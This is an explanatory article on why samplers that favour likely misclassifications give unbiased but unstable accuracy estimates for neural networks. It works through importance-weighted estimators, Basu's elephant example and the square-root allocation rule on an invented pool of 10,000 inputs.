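# Why samplers that target rare misclassifications produce unstable accuracy estimates for neural networks

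## Estimating a neural network's accuracy from a small number of labels

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy is the share of inputs that it assigns to the right class. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, which people usually have to supply by hand, so testers label a small sample and estimate the accuracy from that. Some sampling methods favour inputs that the network probably gets wrong, then correct the estimate to account for this. The corrected estimate is right on average, but in a single round of testing it can barely change for a long time and then move by many percentage points when one unexpected failure turns up. This behaviour is easiest to understand by comparison with sampling in which every input has the same chance of selection.

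### The task

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that wants to use a neural network to classify MRI scans as malignant or benign. A foreign company trained the network on its own data. The hospital has different patients and scanners, so it needs its own estimate of the network's accuracy. It can collect scans easily, but labeling a scan correctly may require a biopsy.

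Labels are expensive in more routine settings too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or roughly $3,900 per contract. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested networks that look for security holes in code, where checking an answer can require a security analyst. Because the expert's time is scarce, the researchers fix the number of labels in advance instead of taking a percentage of the available inputs.

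All of these cases have the same structure. The tester has a pool of N unlabelled inputs (the software-testing literature calls it the "operational dataset") and a labelling budget of n labels, with n much smaller than N. A failure is an input in the pool that the network classifies wrongly. Write zᵢ = 1 if input i is a failure and zᵢ = 0 if it is not. The failure rate is then

θ = (1/N) Σ zᵢ, summed over the whole pool,

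and the accuracy is 1 − θ. Note that θ is a fixed number, a fact about this network and this pool. The only randomness comes from the choice of which inputs to label.

A closely related problem in machine learning is called active testing. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian et al., 2026) also uses a fixed pool and a small budget, but lets zᵢ be any measure of how bad a prediction is, so the method also covers networks that predict quantities. Here a prediction is either right or wrong, and studies of this version commonly use a budget of 200 labels and often repeat the experiment with budgets from 50 to 800.

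### Simple random sampling and its error

The obvious approach is simple random sampling: pick inputs for labelling with equal probability, and take the share of failures among them as the estimate,

θ̂ = (failures found) / n.

This estimator is unbiased, so if many testers each drew their own sample, the average of their estimates would approach θ. Any one estimate could still be far from θ. The variance measures how much the estimates spread out, as the average squared distance between the individual estimates and their mean.

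The variance takes only a few steps to derive. A randomly picked input is a failure with probability θ, so z has mean θ. Since z is either 0 or 1, z² equals z, and the mean of z² is θ as well. The variance of a single result is therefore θ − θ², or θ(1 − θ). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n:

Var(θ̂) = θ(1 − θ)/n.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error. The formula gives the same result for accuracy and failure rate because swapping θ and 1 − θ doesn't change it. It assumes that the tester may draw the same input twice. Ruling out repeats multiplies the variance by (N − n)/(N − 1), which is 0.98 for n = 200 labels from a pool of N = 10,000 inputs, so the difference is small.

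Suppose a network is 99% accurate and the tester can label 200 randomly sampled inputs. The tester expects 200 × 0.01 = 2 failures, and the standard error of the accuracy estimate is √(0.01 × 0.99/200) = 0.0070, or 0.70 percentage points. That is small compared with the 3.5 points that the same number of labels would give for a network that is right half the time. Random sampling therefore has a low absolute error on accurate networks, which makes it a hard baseline to beat. However, it estimates the failure rate poorly, because the standard error is 70% of the failure rate itself.

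With 200 labels, each failure found lowers the estimate by half a percentage point, so the possible estimates are 100%, 99.5%, 99% and so on. If the true accuracy is 99%, the chance of finding no failures is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Around 40% of testers would find fewer than two failures and overestimate the network's accuracy, while 32% would find more than two and underestimate it. The estimator is still unbiased because the underestimates are larger on average, with some testers finding five or six failures.

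The 13% who find no failures also get a misleading standard error. They do not know θ, so they have to put their estimate θ̂ into the standard error formula, which returns zero when θ̂ = 0. They would then report 100% accuracy with no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues warn against this and recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an interval for proportions whose width stays above zero even when the estimate is 0 or 1. For zero failures in 200 labels, the 95% Wilson interval puts the accuracy between 98.1% and 100%, which contains the true value of 99%.

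Real experiments behave much as the formula predicts. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021), which introduced the sampler DeepEST, tested a network that misclassified 95 of 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Over 30 repetitions, random samples of 200 digits contained 1.90 failures on average, exactly the expected 200 × 0.0095. At a low labelling budget, 18 of 30 repetitions found no failures and reported 100% accuracy. A budget of 50 labels would produce about that many, since the chance of a sample containing no failures would be 0.9905⁵⁰, or 0.62.

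### Scoring an estimator over repeated runs

Researchers who compare sampling methods use pools where they already know every label. They run each method many times (30 is usual), pretending not to know, and compare the estimates with the truth. The standard score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( (1/R) Σ (θ̂ᵣ − θ)² ), summed over the R runs.

The mean squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so the RMSE of an unbiased method estimates its standard error.

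RMSE gives large misses a great deal of weight because it squares each error. If 29 out of 30 runs miss by half a point and one misses by 20 points, the RMSE is 3.7 points, which matches none of the runs. In *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a comparison of eight sampling methods, a few outlying runs gave one method by far the worst RMSE. *DeepSample* therefore also uses the RMedSE, the square root of the *median* squared error, which is unaffected by how far out the worst runs lie. In the invented example, the RMedSE is 0.5 points.

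RMedSE describes a typical run fairly well, but a tester with enough labels for only one run can't know whether that run is typical. Comparing RMSE with RMedSE is often more informative than either score alone. If the RMSE is several times larger, the method usually estimates accuracy well but occasionally makes very large errors.

### Why testers want more failures

Two failures out of 200 labels may be enough for a rough accuracy figure, but testers can learn little from them about what sort of input the network gets wrong, and have few such inputs to use for retraining. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of testing to a small language model that judges whether reviews are positive, and calls mispredictions critical for debugging and retraining. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues,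 2026), a Google DeepMind project on testing generative models, adds that small samples may miss rare but important failures.

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stops labelling once the estimated rate of fault discovery drops below c/v, where c is the cost of a label and v is the value of finding a fault. Random sampling finds, on average, one failure per hundred labels when a network is 99% accurate. If each failure counts as a fault, the rule justifies random sampling as a way to find failures only when a failure is worth at least a hundred times the cost of a label.

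The DeepEST paper (Guerriero et al.) calls the underlying problem the "imitation bias" of operational testing. A representative sample contains the same small proportion of failures as the pool, so nearly all of the labelling budget is spent confirming that correct predictions are correct. In the running example, this takes 198 of the 200 labels. The name is a little misleading because simple random sampling is statistically unbiased, and the objection is that it wastes labels.

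They also object that if conditions change after testing, a sample that accurately represents the old conditions will overstate the accuracy that users experience. This is true, but the problem is that the pool is out of date. Any unbiased method applied to that pool estimates the same θ, so a different sampling method would not fix it.

It is not settled how useful the extra failures are. Li and colleagues argue that a single failing input is hardly any help in debugging a neural network, because there is no line of code to fix and some errors are unavoidable if the network is to generalise well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* that several failures may also share one cause, so the number of failures can overstate the number of faults. They treat finding faults, estimating performance and choosing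 data for retraining as three different goals. In their experiments with 15 selection methods, the rankings for the first two goals were mostly stable across budgets, while results for retraining fluctuated considerably. A large set of failures is probably useful to a developer, but the sampler that finds the most failures may not yield the best retrained network.

### Guessing which inputs will fail

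To find more failures, a tester needs a way to guess which inputs will fail before labeling them. A risk score, written χ and usually called an "auxiliary variable" in papers, is a number computed for every input in the pool without using its label. A higher score is supposed to mean that a failure is more likely. Three such scores are common in this literature.

The simplest uses confidence. A classifier typically outputs a probability for each class and predicts the class with the largest one; that largest probability is its confidence. The risk score is

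χ = 1 − confidence.

If a digit classifier assigns "7" a confidence of 0.97, the score is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. If it assigns 0.55 to "7" and 0.40 to "1", the score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The classifier outputs its confidence with every prediction, so obtaining it takes no extra work.

The other two scores, introduced by Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, use neuron outputs to measure how much an input differs from the training data. An input's activation trace is the list of values that a chosen set of neurons output when the network processes it. One can then measure how far a new input's trace is from the traces of the training examples.

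Likelihood-based surprise adequacy, or LSA, asks how crowded the neighbourhood is. It takes the traces of the training examples that belong to the predicted class, places a small smooth bump on each, and adds the bumps up to get an estimated density f̂. The score is

LSA(x) = −log f̂(x),

where f̂(x) is the density at the new input's trace. Inputs that land where training examples are sparse get a high score.

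Distance-based surprise adequacy, or DSA, looks at the boundary between classes. Find the training example of the predicted class whose trace lies nearest to that of the new input, and call the distance between the two dist_a. From *that training example*, find the nearest one of any other class, and call this distance dist_b. Then

DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b.

With dist_b = 8, an input at distance 2 from its own class scores 0.25 and one at distance 6 scores 0.75. Two later papers, DeepSample and one by Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, instead describe the second distance as starting from the new input itself, which gives different values.

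Kim and colleagues also used surprise to choose extra training data. Retraining on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) that covered a broad range of surprise improved accuracy on such examples by up to 77.5%. This result supports varying the retraining inputs more than it supports concentrating on the riskiest ones.

Surprise takes more computation than confidence. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) note in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* that the number of distance calculations grows quadratically and can become prohibitive, although their faster implementation cut the time by up to 97%. Computing surprise is still usually much cheaper than obtaining a label that requires a biopsy.

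### The example pool

All the worked examples from here on use an invented pool of 10,000 inputs with 100 failures, so θ is 1% and the accuracy is 99%. This is very close to the MNIST network above, which has 95 failures. A risk score flags 500 of the inputs as suspicious, including half of the failures.

| Part of the pool | Inputs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 50 | 10% |
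| Not flagged | 9,500 | 50 | 0.53% |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

This risk score is useful but far from perfect. A flagged input is 19 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, and the flagged inputs contain half of all the failures while making up only a twentieth of the pool. However, nine in ten flagged inputs are classified correctly, and the other 50 failures are scattered among the 9,500 unflagged inputs.

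Simple random sampling does not use the flags. Of 200 labels, about ten go to flagged inputs and 190 to the rest, and the tester can expect one failure from each group. To find more failures, the tester could use more of the labels on the 500 flagged inputs, but would then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven selection.

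## Why one newly found failure can move the estimate by many points

Suppose the tester makes 200 draws from the example pool and takes 95% of them from the 500 flagged inputs. One flagged input in ten fails, so about 19 draws find a failure, compared with two under simple random sampling. But 19 out of 200 is 9.5%, far above the pool's failure rate of 1%. To correct for this, the tester counts each flagged failure as much less than one failure and each unflagged failure as much more than one. The large weight on unflagged failures makes the estimate unstable.

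### Weighting each result

Write πᵢ for the selection probability of input i, the chance that a given draw lands on it. These probabilities add up to 1 over the pool, and the tester may draw the same input more than once. As before, z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct prediction. The tester multiplies each z by the weight 1/(Nπ) and averages over the n draws:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ z/(Nπ), summed over the n draws.

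This is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, which takes its name from the American survey statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz. The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines. A draw lands on input i with probability πᵢ, so the mean of one weighted result is

E[z/(Nπ)] = Σ πᵢ · zᵢ/(Nπᵢ) = (1/N) Σ zᵢ = θ, summed over the whole pool,

and the average of n such results also has mean θ.

The proof works because πᵢ cancels. An input with half the usual chance of selection is selected half as often and counts double when it is. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the risk score is poor, provided that every failure has some chance of selection. A tester could even base the selection probabilities on the file size of each photograph. Guerriero and colleagues note in *DeepSample* that simple random sampling is the special case in which π = 1/N for every input. All the weights are then 1,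 and the formula reduces to the number of failures found divided by n.

Some samplers never pick the same input twice. For these, survey statisticians use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, give a version for averages, which for a failure rate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ z/Π, summed over the labelled inputs.

The capital Πᵢ is the inclusion probability, the chance that input i ends up anywhere in the finished sample. Input i contributes zᵢ/(NΠᵢ) with probability Πᵢ and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore zᵢ/N, and these averages add up to θ.

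The two estimators usually behave alike, because an input with a very small selection probability π has an inclusion probability of about nπ after n draws. Guerriero and colleagues expect little difference in large pools, where a sampler will rarely pick the same input twice. Repeats are more common when the sampler concentrates on a small group. If 190 draws go to 500 flagged inputs, about 32 will land on an input the tester has already labelled. But the large jumps come from the 9,500 unflagged inputs, which are almost never drawn twice, so ruling out repeats does not prevent the jumps.

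Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, point out that Horvitz-Thompson corresponds to importance sampling in computational statistics, which estimates an average by drawing some regions more often than others and reweighting the results. Datta and Polson warn that badly chosen sampling probabilities can make the variance of importance sampling very large.

### What each new label does to the running estimate

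Let θ̂ₘ be the estimate of the failure rate after m draws. It is the sum of the weighted results divided by m, so the sum itself is m·θ̂ₘ. Draw number m adds one more weighted result to the previous sum:

m·θ̂ₘ = (m − 1)·θ̂ₘ₋₁ + weight·z.

Dividing by m and rearranging gives

θ̂ₘ = θ̂ₘ₋₁ + (weight·z − θ̂ₘ₋₁)/m.

Each draw moves the estimate towards the newest weighted result, by 1/m of the distance between them.

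In the example, an input's weight, 1/(10,000π), equals its group's share of the pool divided by its group's share of the selection probability. The 500 flagged inputs make up 5% of the pool and share 95% of the selection probability, so each has a weight of 5%/95% = 0.053. The 9,500 unflagged inputs make up 95% of the pool and share 5% of the selection probability, so each has a weight of 95%/5% = 19. One unflagged failure therefore counts as much as 361 flagged ones.

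Suppose the estimated failure rate is 0.5% after 99 draws. The next draw changes it as follows.

| Draw 100 turns up | Weighted result | Change in estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A correct prediction | 0 | −0.005 points |
| A flagged failure | 0.053 | +0.048 points |
| An unflagged failure | 19 | +19 points |

A correct prediction multiplies the estimated failure rate by (m − 1)/m, whichever group it comes from. The estimate therefore falls very slowly, and an occasional flagged failure raises it slightly. On a graph with an axis from 0 to 100%, the line would look flat.

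An unflagged failure adds about 19/m to the estimated failure rate, where m is the number of draws so far. This is 38 points at draw 50 and 9.5 points at draw 200. At draw 10 it would be 190 points, and the estimated accuracy would be about −90%, because the Hansen-Hurwitz formula doesn't keep the estimate between 0 and 100%. Guerriero and colleagues call these jumps "spikes" and attribute them to failures whose risk score indicated a correct prediction.

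After the jump, each further draw m again multiplies the old estimate by (m − 1)/m, so the failure's contribution at any later draw m is 19/m. A 38-point jump at draw 50 shrinks to 19 points by draw 100, 9.5 points by draw 200 and 2.4 points by draw 800. The tester has to double the number of draws to halve the contribution. The timing of the failure therefore doesn't affect the final estimate. Whether the unflagged failure turned up at draw 50 or draw 200, it accounts for 9.5 points at draw 200.

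After a jump, finding another flagged failure can make the network look slightly *more* accurate. If the estimated failure rate is 10%, for example, a flagged failure with a weighted result of 0.053 lowers the estimate because 0.053 is less than 10%.

*Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) offers a way to picture the weights. If a unit had one chance in ten of entering the sample, the statistician can imagine a population that contains this unit and nine others exactly like it. An unflagged input has about one chance in 950 of entering a sample of 200, so if one is sampled and fails, the tester in effect imagines 949 more failures like it. That makes 950 failures in a pool of 10,000, or 9.5%, when the unflagged group contains only 50.

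### Typical runs and rare runs

A single draw has a 0.05 × 50/9,500 = 0.026% chance of finding an unflagged failure, so the chance of finding none in 200 draws is (1 − 0.00026)²⁰⁰, or about 95%. The flagged group is far more predictable. It yields about 19 failures, each adding 0.053/200 to the estimate, for a total of 0.5%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how many unflagged failures are drawn.

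| Unflagged failures found | Chance | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | about 99.5% |
| One | 5.0% | about 90% |
| Two or more | 0.1% | about 80.5% or lower |

The estimator is still unbiased. A run finds 200 × 0.00026 = 0.053 unflagged failures on average, and each lowers the estimated accuracy by 9.5 points, for an average reduction of 0.5 points per run. Subtracting this from 99.5% gives the true accuracy of 99%. But the typical run overestimates accuracy by half a point, and about one run in twenty underestimates it by nine points or more, which balances the small overestimates.

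The underlying problem is that the unflagged group makes up 95% of the pool (9,500 inputs) but gets only about ten of the 200 labels. Simple random sampling would have given it about 190. With ten labels, the observed failure rate can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, while the true rate in this group is 0.53%.

A typical run also looks more precise than it is. If no unflagged failure turns up, the estimate varies only with the number of flagged failures, and its standard deviation is about 0.11 points. A tester who calculates a standard error from the labelled results will get roughly that figure and might report an accuracy of 99.5%, plus or minus 0.2 points, which excludes the true value. Across all runs, including those with jumps, the standard error is 2.2 points, about three times the 0.70 points of simple random sampling. The median error is half a point under both methods, so the failure-seeking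 sampler isn't more accurate in a typical run either. Its advantage is that about 19 draws land on failures instead of two.

Sending an even larger share of the draws to the flagged group makes the jumps rarer and bigger. If 99% of the draws go to that group, an unflagged failure has a weight of 95. Only about 1% of runs would contain such a failure, but that failure would add 47.5 points.

### Basu's elephants

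In *An Essay on the Logical Foundations of Survey Sampling* (1971), the statistician Debabrata Basu gives an extreme example of the same arithmetic. A circus owner is about to ship 50 elephants and needs a rough estimate of their total weight. Weighing an elephant is a nuisance, so the owner wants to weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that an elephant named Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

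The circus statistician protests that this cannot give an unbiased estimate. They compromise on a random draw in which Sambo has a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants has a 1/4,900 chance. The draw selects Sambo, and the owner again wants to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. The statistician insists on the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which estimates the herd's total weight by dividing the selected elephant's weight by its selection probability. This gives 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If the draw had selected Jumbo, a big elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

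Suppose, for illustration, that Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, Jumbo weighs 6 and the whole herd weighs 200. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes if the draw selects Sambo and 29,400 tonnes if it selects Jumbo. It is still unbiased. In the average over all possible draws, each elephant contributes its selection probability times its weight divided by that same probability, which is just its weight, and the 50 weights add up to 200 tonnes. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011), a commentary on the essay, stresses that the estimate is far from the true total in *every* possible sample. The example pool has a milder form of this problem, with most estimates near 99.5%, a few near 90% and almost none near 99%.

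*Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011) reprints the essay with other statisticians' comments and Basu's reply. J. C. Koop blamed the sampling design, arguing that the statistician had a list of old weights and should have made each elephant's selection probability proportional to its weight on that list. If every elephant had since grown by the same percentage, dividing the selected elephant's present weight by its selection probability would give the true total whichever elephant was drawn, so the estimator would have no variance. V. P. Godambe similarly objected that Basu ignored the link between selection probabilities and prior knowledge.

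The same criticism applies to the example pool. A flagged input is 19 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, but the sampler is 361 times as likely to pick it. The tester has set the probabilities as if the risk score predicted failures much better than it does, and a less lopsided split would produce smaller jumps. However, the tester cannot achieve Koop's perfect design. Elephants of similar age plausibly grow by similar percentages, so the old list predicts the new weights fairly well. But a network's result on an input is either 0 or 1, so when an input with a very low risk score fails, its z is still 1, and the tester had no way to set its selection probability in proportion to that.

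Jaroslav Hájek suggested a different estimator, which divides the weighted sum of the sampled elephants' new weights by the weighted sum of their old ones, then multiplies by the herd's old total. With only one elephant in the sample, the selection probability cancels, and the estimate is the herd's old total multiplied by the ratio of that elephant's new weight to its old weight. This is sensible even if the elephant is Jumbo. Hájek accepted that the estimator has a small bias.

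The equivalent for a failure rate, called a normalised estimator, is to divide the sum of the weighted results by the sum of the weights instead of by n. According to *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026), it usually has a smaller variance than Horvitz-Thompson. The estimated failure rate also cannot exceed 100%, which rules out results like an accuracy of −90%. But it would barely help in the example. With 190 flagged and ten unflagged inputs in the sample, the weights add up to 190 × 0.053 + 10 × 19 ≈ 200, which is about the same as n, so an unflagged failure still adds 9.5 points.

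Normalising corrects the circus statistician's estimate because elephants have broadly similar weights. Datta and Polson list similar values among the conditions that favour normalising. In their simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, it cut the mean squared error by 77% when the probability of a "yes" ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, but by only 37% when it ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. A failure rate of 1% is much lower than that, so normalising probably helps little for accurate networks.

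Neither reply satisfied Basu. If the owner has good reason to think the elephants grew in proportion, they can use the ratio on any convenient elephant, and the selection probabilities add nothing. Basu also thought the Horvitz-Thompson method contradicted itself, because it gives the most weight to the units the surveyor most wanted to avoid. Failure-seeking sampling fits this description, because the tester mostly avoids unflagged inputs and then lets a single one of them decide the result.

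Basu's alternative is less convincing for neural networks. The owner has records and an experienced trainer to support the belief that Sambo is average. A tester who relied on the risk score in the same way would have to assume that the unflagged inputs are safe, which is one of the things the test needs to establish. Basu accepted that a random sample can be necessary to guard against unknown biases, and the tester needs that protection.

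### What unbiasedness is worth in a single run

Basu thought the whole controversy came down to the difference between an estimate, which is the number the surveyor ends up with, and an estimator, which is the rule for producing a number from any possible sample. Unbiasedness is a property of the rule. A tester who has finished labelling has a single number, probably about 99.5% and possibly about 90%, and the fact that the rule averages 99% does not bring that number any closer to the truth.

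To judge whether an estimate is believable, Basu also proposed subtracting what is already known from the sample and asking whether the remainder is a reasonable guess about everything left unexamined. The estimate from a run that ends at 90% fails this test. The tester has seen about 20 failures and estimates that the pool contains 1,000. Most of the other 980 would have to be in the unflagged group, and the only evidence for them is one failure. The estimate from a typical run also fails, because the tester has seen only about ten correct predictions in the unflagged group and estimates that the other 9,490 inputs there contain no failures.

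The jumps are especially awkward when a tester compares networks. Suppose two networks are both 99% accurate, with the same split between flagged and unflagged failures, and the tester samples separately for each. In about one comparison in ten, the tester will find an unflagged failure for only one of them and see a gap of roughly 9.5 points between two equally accurate networks.

Hájek held that unbiasedness matters only because a badly biased estimate is poor whatever its other merits. His view has some merit, and it also explains why testers shouldn't drop the large weights. A tester who ignored the unflagged group would report 99.5% no matter how many labels they paid for. With the weights, the estimate eventually settles at 99%. An unflagged failure turns up once in 3,800 draws on average, and at draw 3,800 it adds 19/3,800, or 0.5 points, which is the share of the pool that unflagged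 failures make up. One that turns up in the first 200 draws comes much earlier than average, so its contribution is much too large. Brewer reaches a similar conclusion about surveys. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator protects against a wrong model as the sample grows, but statisticians with a small sample may badly need a model.

By this standard, 200 draws is a small sample. Suppose the unflagged group contained 250 failures instead of 50, making the network 97% accurate. The estimator would still be unbiased, but 77% of runs would find no unflagged failure and estimate accuracy at about 99.5%, the same estimate such runs give for the better network. With simple random sampling of 200 labels, fewer than 2% of runs would give an estimate that high.

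## Why the best sampling for finding failures is not the best for measuring accuracy

In the example pool, the tester chose arbitrarily to send 95% of the draws to flagged inputs. A share of 20%, 50% or 99% would also give an unbiased estimate. The tester can expect to find more failures as the share approaches 100%, but the accuracy estimate is most precise when the share is about 19%.

### The variance for any selection probabilities

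Let p be an input's probability of failing given the information available to the sampler. In the example, that information is only the flag, so p is 0.1 for a flagged input and 50/9,500, or about 0.0053, for an unflagged one. In general, inputs with the same available information share one selection probability π, and p is the fraction of them that fail. The average of p over the pool is θ.

One draw gives the weighted result z/(Nπ), which has mean θ. Its variance is the mean of its square minus θ². Since z² equals z, the mean of the square is

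E[(z/(Nπ))²] = Σ πᵢ · pᵢ/(N²πᵢ²) = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the whole pool.

Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n:

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) [ (1/N²) Σ p/π − θ² ].

The tester's choice of sampling method affects only the sum Σ p/π, where p is an input's chance of failing and π is its chance of being selected. The sum is large when the sampler rarely selects inputs that occasionally fail. An unflagged input has only a 1 in 190 chance of failing, but there are 9,500 such inputs, and a very small π makes each of their terms large.

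Simple random sampling provides a check on the formula. With π = 1/N, the sum is N · Σ p = N²θ, and the formula gives (θ − θ²)/n, which is the familiar θ(1 − θ)/n.

### Perfect foresight

Suppose p were perfectly accurate, equal to 1 for the 100 failures and 0 for everything else. The sampler could then select each failure with probability 1/100 and never select a correct prediction. Every draw would be a failure with a weight of 1/(10,000 × 1/100) = 0.01, so the estimated failure rate would be exactly 1% after the first label and after every later one.

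The formula gives the same result. The sum now includes only the 100 failures, each contributing 1/(1/100) = 100, for a total of 10,000. Dividing by N² gives 0.0001, which equals θ², so the variance is zero.

Under these conditions the best sampler for finding failures is also the best one for measuring accuracy, which may be why the two goals seem to go together. But to set these probabilities, the tester must already know how many failures there are, which would make testing unnecessary. Probabilities that are only slightly wrong are also dangerous, because if the sampler wrongly gave one failure a selection probability of zero, no number of labels would bring it into the estimate.

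A real risk score gives probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The network classifies nine in ten flagged inputs correctly, and the sampler cannot distinguish these from the misclassified tenth.

### The square-root rule

The best selection probabilities make Σ p/π as small as possible while adding up to 1. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which holds for any two lists of numbers a and b, gives the answer:

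(Σ ab)² ≤ Σ a² · Σ b².

Put a = √(p/π) and b = √π. Then ab = √p, and Σ b² = Σ π = 1, so

(Σ √p)² ≤ Σ p/π.

The left side does not depend on π, so the sum can never fall below it. The two sides are equal when a is proportional to b, which happens when π is proportional to √p. This is the square-root rule, and the smallest possible variance is

(1/n) [ (average of √p)² − θ² ].

In the example, a flagged input is 19 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, so the rule makes it √19, or about 4.4, times as likely to be drawn. Each group's share of the draws is proportional to its size times the square root of its failure rate. This is 500 × √0.1 ≈ 158 for the flagged group and 9,500 × √0.00526 ≈ 689 for the unflagged group, so 18.7% of the draws go to flagged inputs.

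The square root appears because a label helps measure accuracy to the extent that its result is uncertain. If we record a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and failures have a small probability p, the result has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is close to √p. Flagged inputs fail much more often than unflagged ones, but the standard deviation of their results is only about four times as large.

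### Sampling in proportion to risk

A tester might think it more natural to match the selection probabilities to the risk itself, making an input that is 19 times as likely to fail 19 times as likely to be picked. This means π = p/(Nθ), where dividing by Nθ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each term of the sum is then

p/π = p · Nθ/p = Nθ.

There are N terms, so Σ p/π = N²θ, exactly as under simple random sampling. The variance is θ(1 − θ)/n.

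The tester follows a perfectly calibrated risk score and finds far more failures, but the accuracy estimate is no more precise than if they had ignored the score. Flagged failures appear more often in the sample and each gets less weight in the estimate, which reduces their contribution to the variance. But unflagged failures appear less often and get more weight, so their contribution rises by the same amount.

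It is also a special case of something more general. If π is proportional to p raised to a power α, then

Σ p/π = (Σ p^α) · (Σ p^(1−α)).

The product is the same for α and 1 − α, so simple random sampling (α = 0) and sampling in proportion to risk (α = 1) have the same variance. The product is smallest under the square-root rule (α = 1/2) and grows as α moves away from 1/2 in either direction, so any α above 1 gives a higher variance than simple random sampling.

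The 95% sampler has α = 2, since it is 361 times as likely to pick a flagged input as an unflagged one, and 361 is 19². Its mirror image has α = −1 and avoids risky inputs, sending only 0.28% of the draws to the flagged group. It would find only about one failure in 200 labels, but its standard error is the same as that of the 95% sampler.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) states instead that the optimal selection probability is proportional to the expected loss, where the loss is any measure of how bad a prediction is. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is p, and this rule gives no improvement over simple random sampling.

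Repeating the derivation for a general loss gives selection probabilities proportional to √E[loss²], and both rules are special cases of this. If the sampler can predict each loss exactly, √E[loss²] equals the loss, which gives the perfect-foresight rule. If the loss is 0 or 1 and the sampler has only the probability p that it is 1, √E[loss²] equals √p.

In their experiments, Berrada and colleagues used the logarithmic loss, which is positive even for correct predictions and varies smoothly with the model's confidence. Their method typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling, so sampling by expected loss can work well for this kind of loss. However, they scored methods by the median squared error, which hides rare bad runs. Testers measuring plain accuracy should also not expect the same gain from this method.

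### Four ways to spend 200 labels

The variance formula is simple for the example pool. If a share s of the draws goes to flagged inputs, each of them has π = s/500, and each unflagged input has π = (1 − s)/9,500. The standard error is then

√( (1/200) [ 0.00025/s + 0.00475/(1 − s) − 0.0001 ] ).

The last column of the table gives the amount that one unflagged failure adds to the estimated failure rate after 200 draws.

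| Sampling | Share of draws to flagged inputs | Failures found, on average | Standard error | One unflagged failure adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 5% | 2.0 | 0.70 points | 0.5 points |
| Square-root rule | 18.7% | 4.6 | 0.59 points | 0.6 points |
| Proportional to p | 50% | 10.5 | 0.70 points | 0.95 points |
| Aggressive | 95% | 19.1 | 2.18 points | 9.5 points |

The square-root rule is the most precise, but not by much. Its variance is 28% lower than that of simple random sampling, so it needs about 143 labels to match the precision of 200 random ones. That saving is worthwhile if each label needs a biopsy. The rule also finds more than twice as many failures as random sampling, though 4.6 is still few to learn from.

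The standard error changes little near its minimum. When 30% of the draws go to flagged inputs, it is 0.61 points and the tester finds 6.7 failures on average. A tester who wants failures as well as a good estimate should probably sample flagged inputs somewhat more often than under the square-root rule, because this finds more failures and at first barely increases the standard error.

Above 50%, the variance of the accuracy estimate rises quickly. Moving from 50% to 95% finds 1.8 times as many failures but multiplies the variance by almost ten. An allocation of 100% finds the most failures, 20, which is only about one more than at 95%. But it leaves the unflagged group untested, so the tester can't estimate the network's overall accuracy.

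The break-even point is 50% because the flagged group contains half of the failures. In any pool with two groups like these, a failure-seeking sampler estimates accuracy more precisely than simple random sampling when the flagged group's share of the draws falls between its share of the pool and its share of the failures.

A sharper risk score widens this range. If the flags caught 90 of the 100 failures, the sampler could send up to 90% of its draws to the flagged group before its estimate became less precise than random sampling. The square-root rule would send 41% and reach a standard error of 0.36 points, about half that of random sampling. But the tester doesn't know what share of the failures the flags have caught. A tester who believes it is 90% when it is really 50%, and so sends close to 90% of the draws to the flagged group, gets a much less precise estimate than random sampling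 would give.

### Earlier versions of the rule

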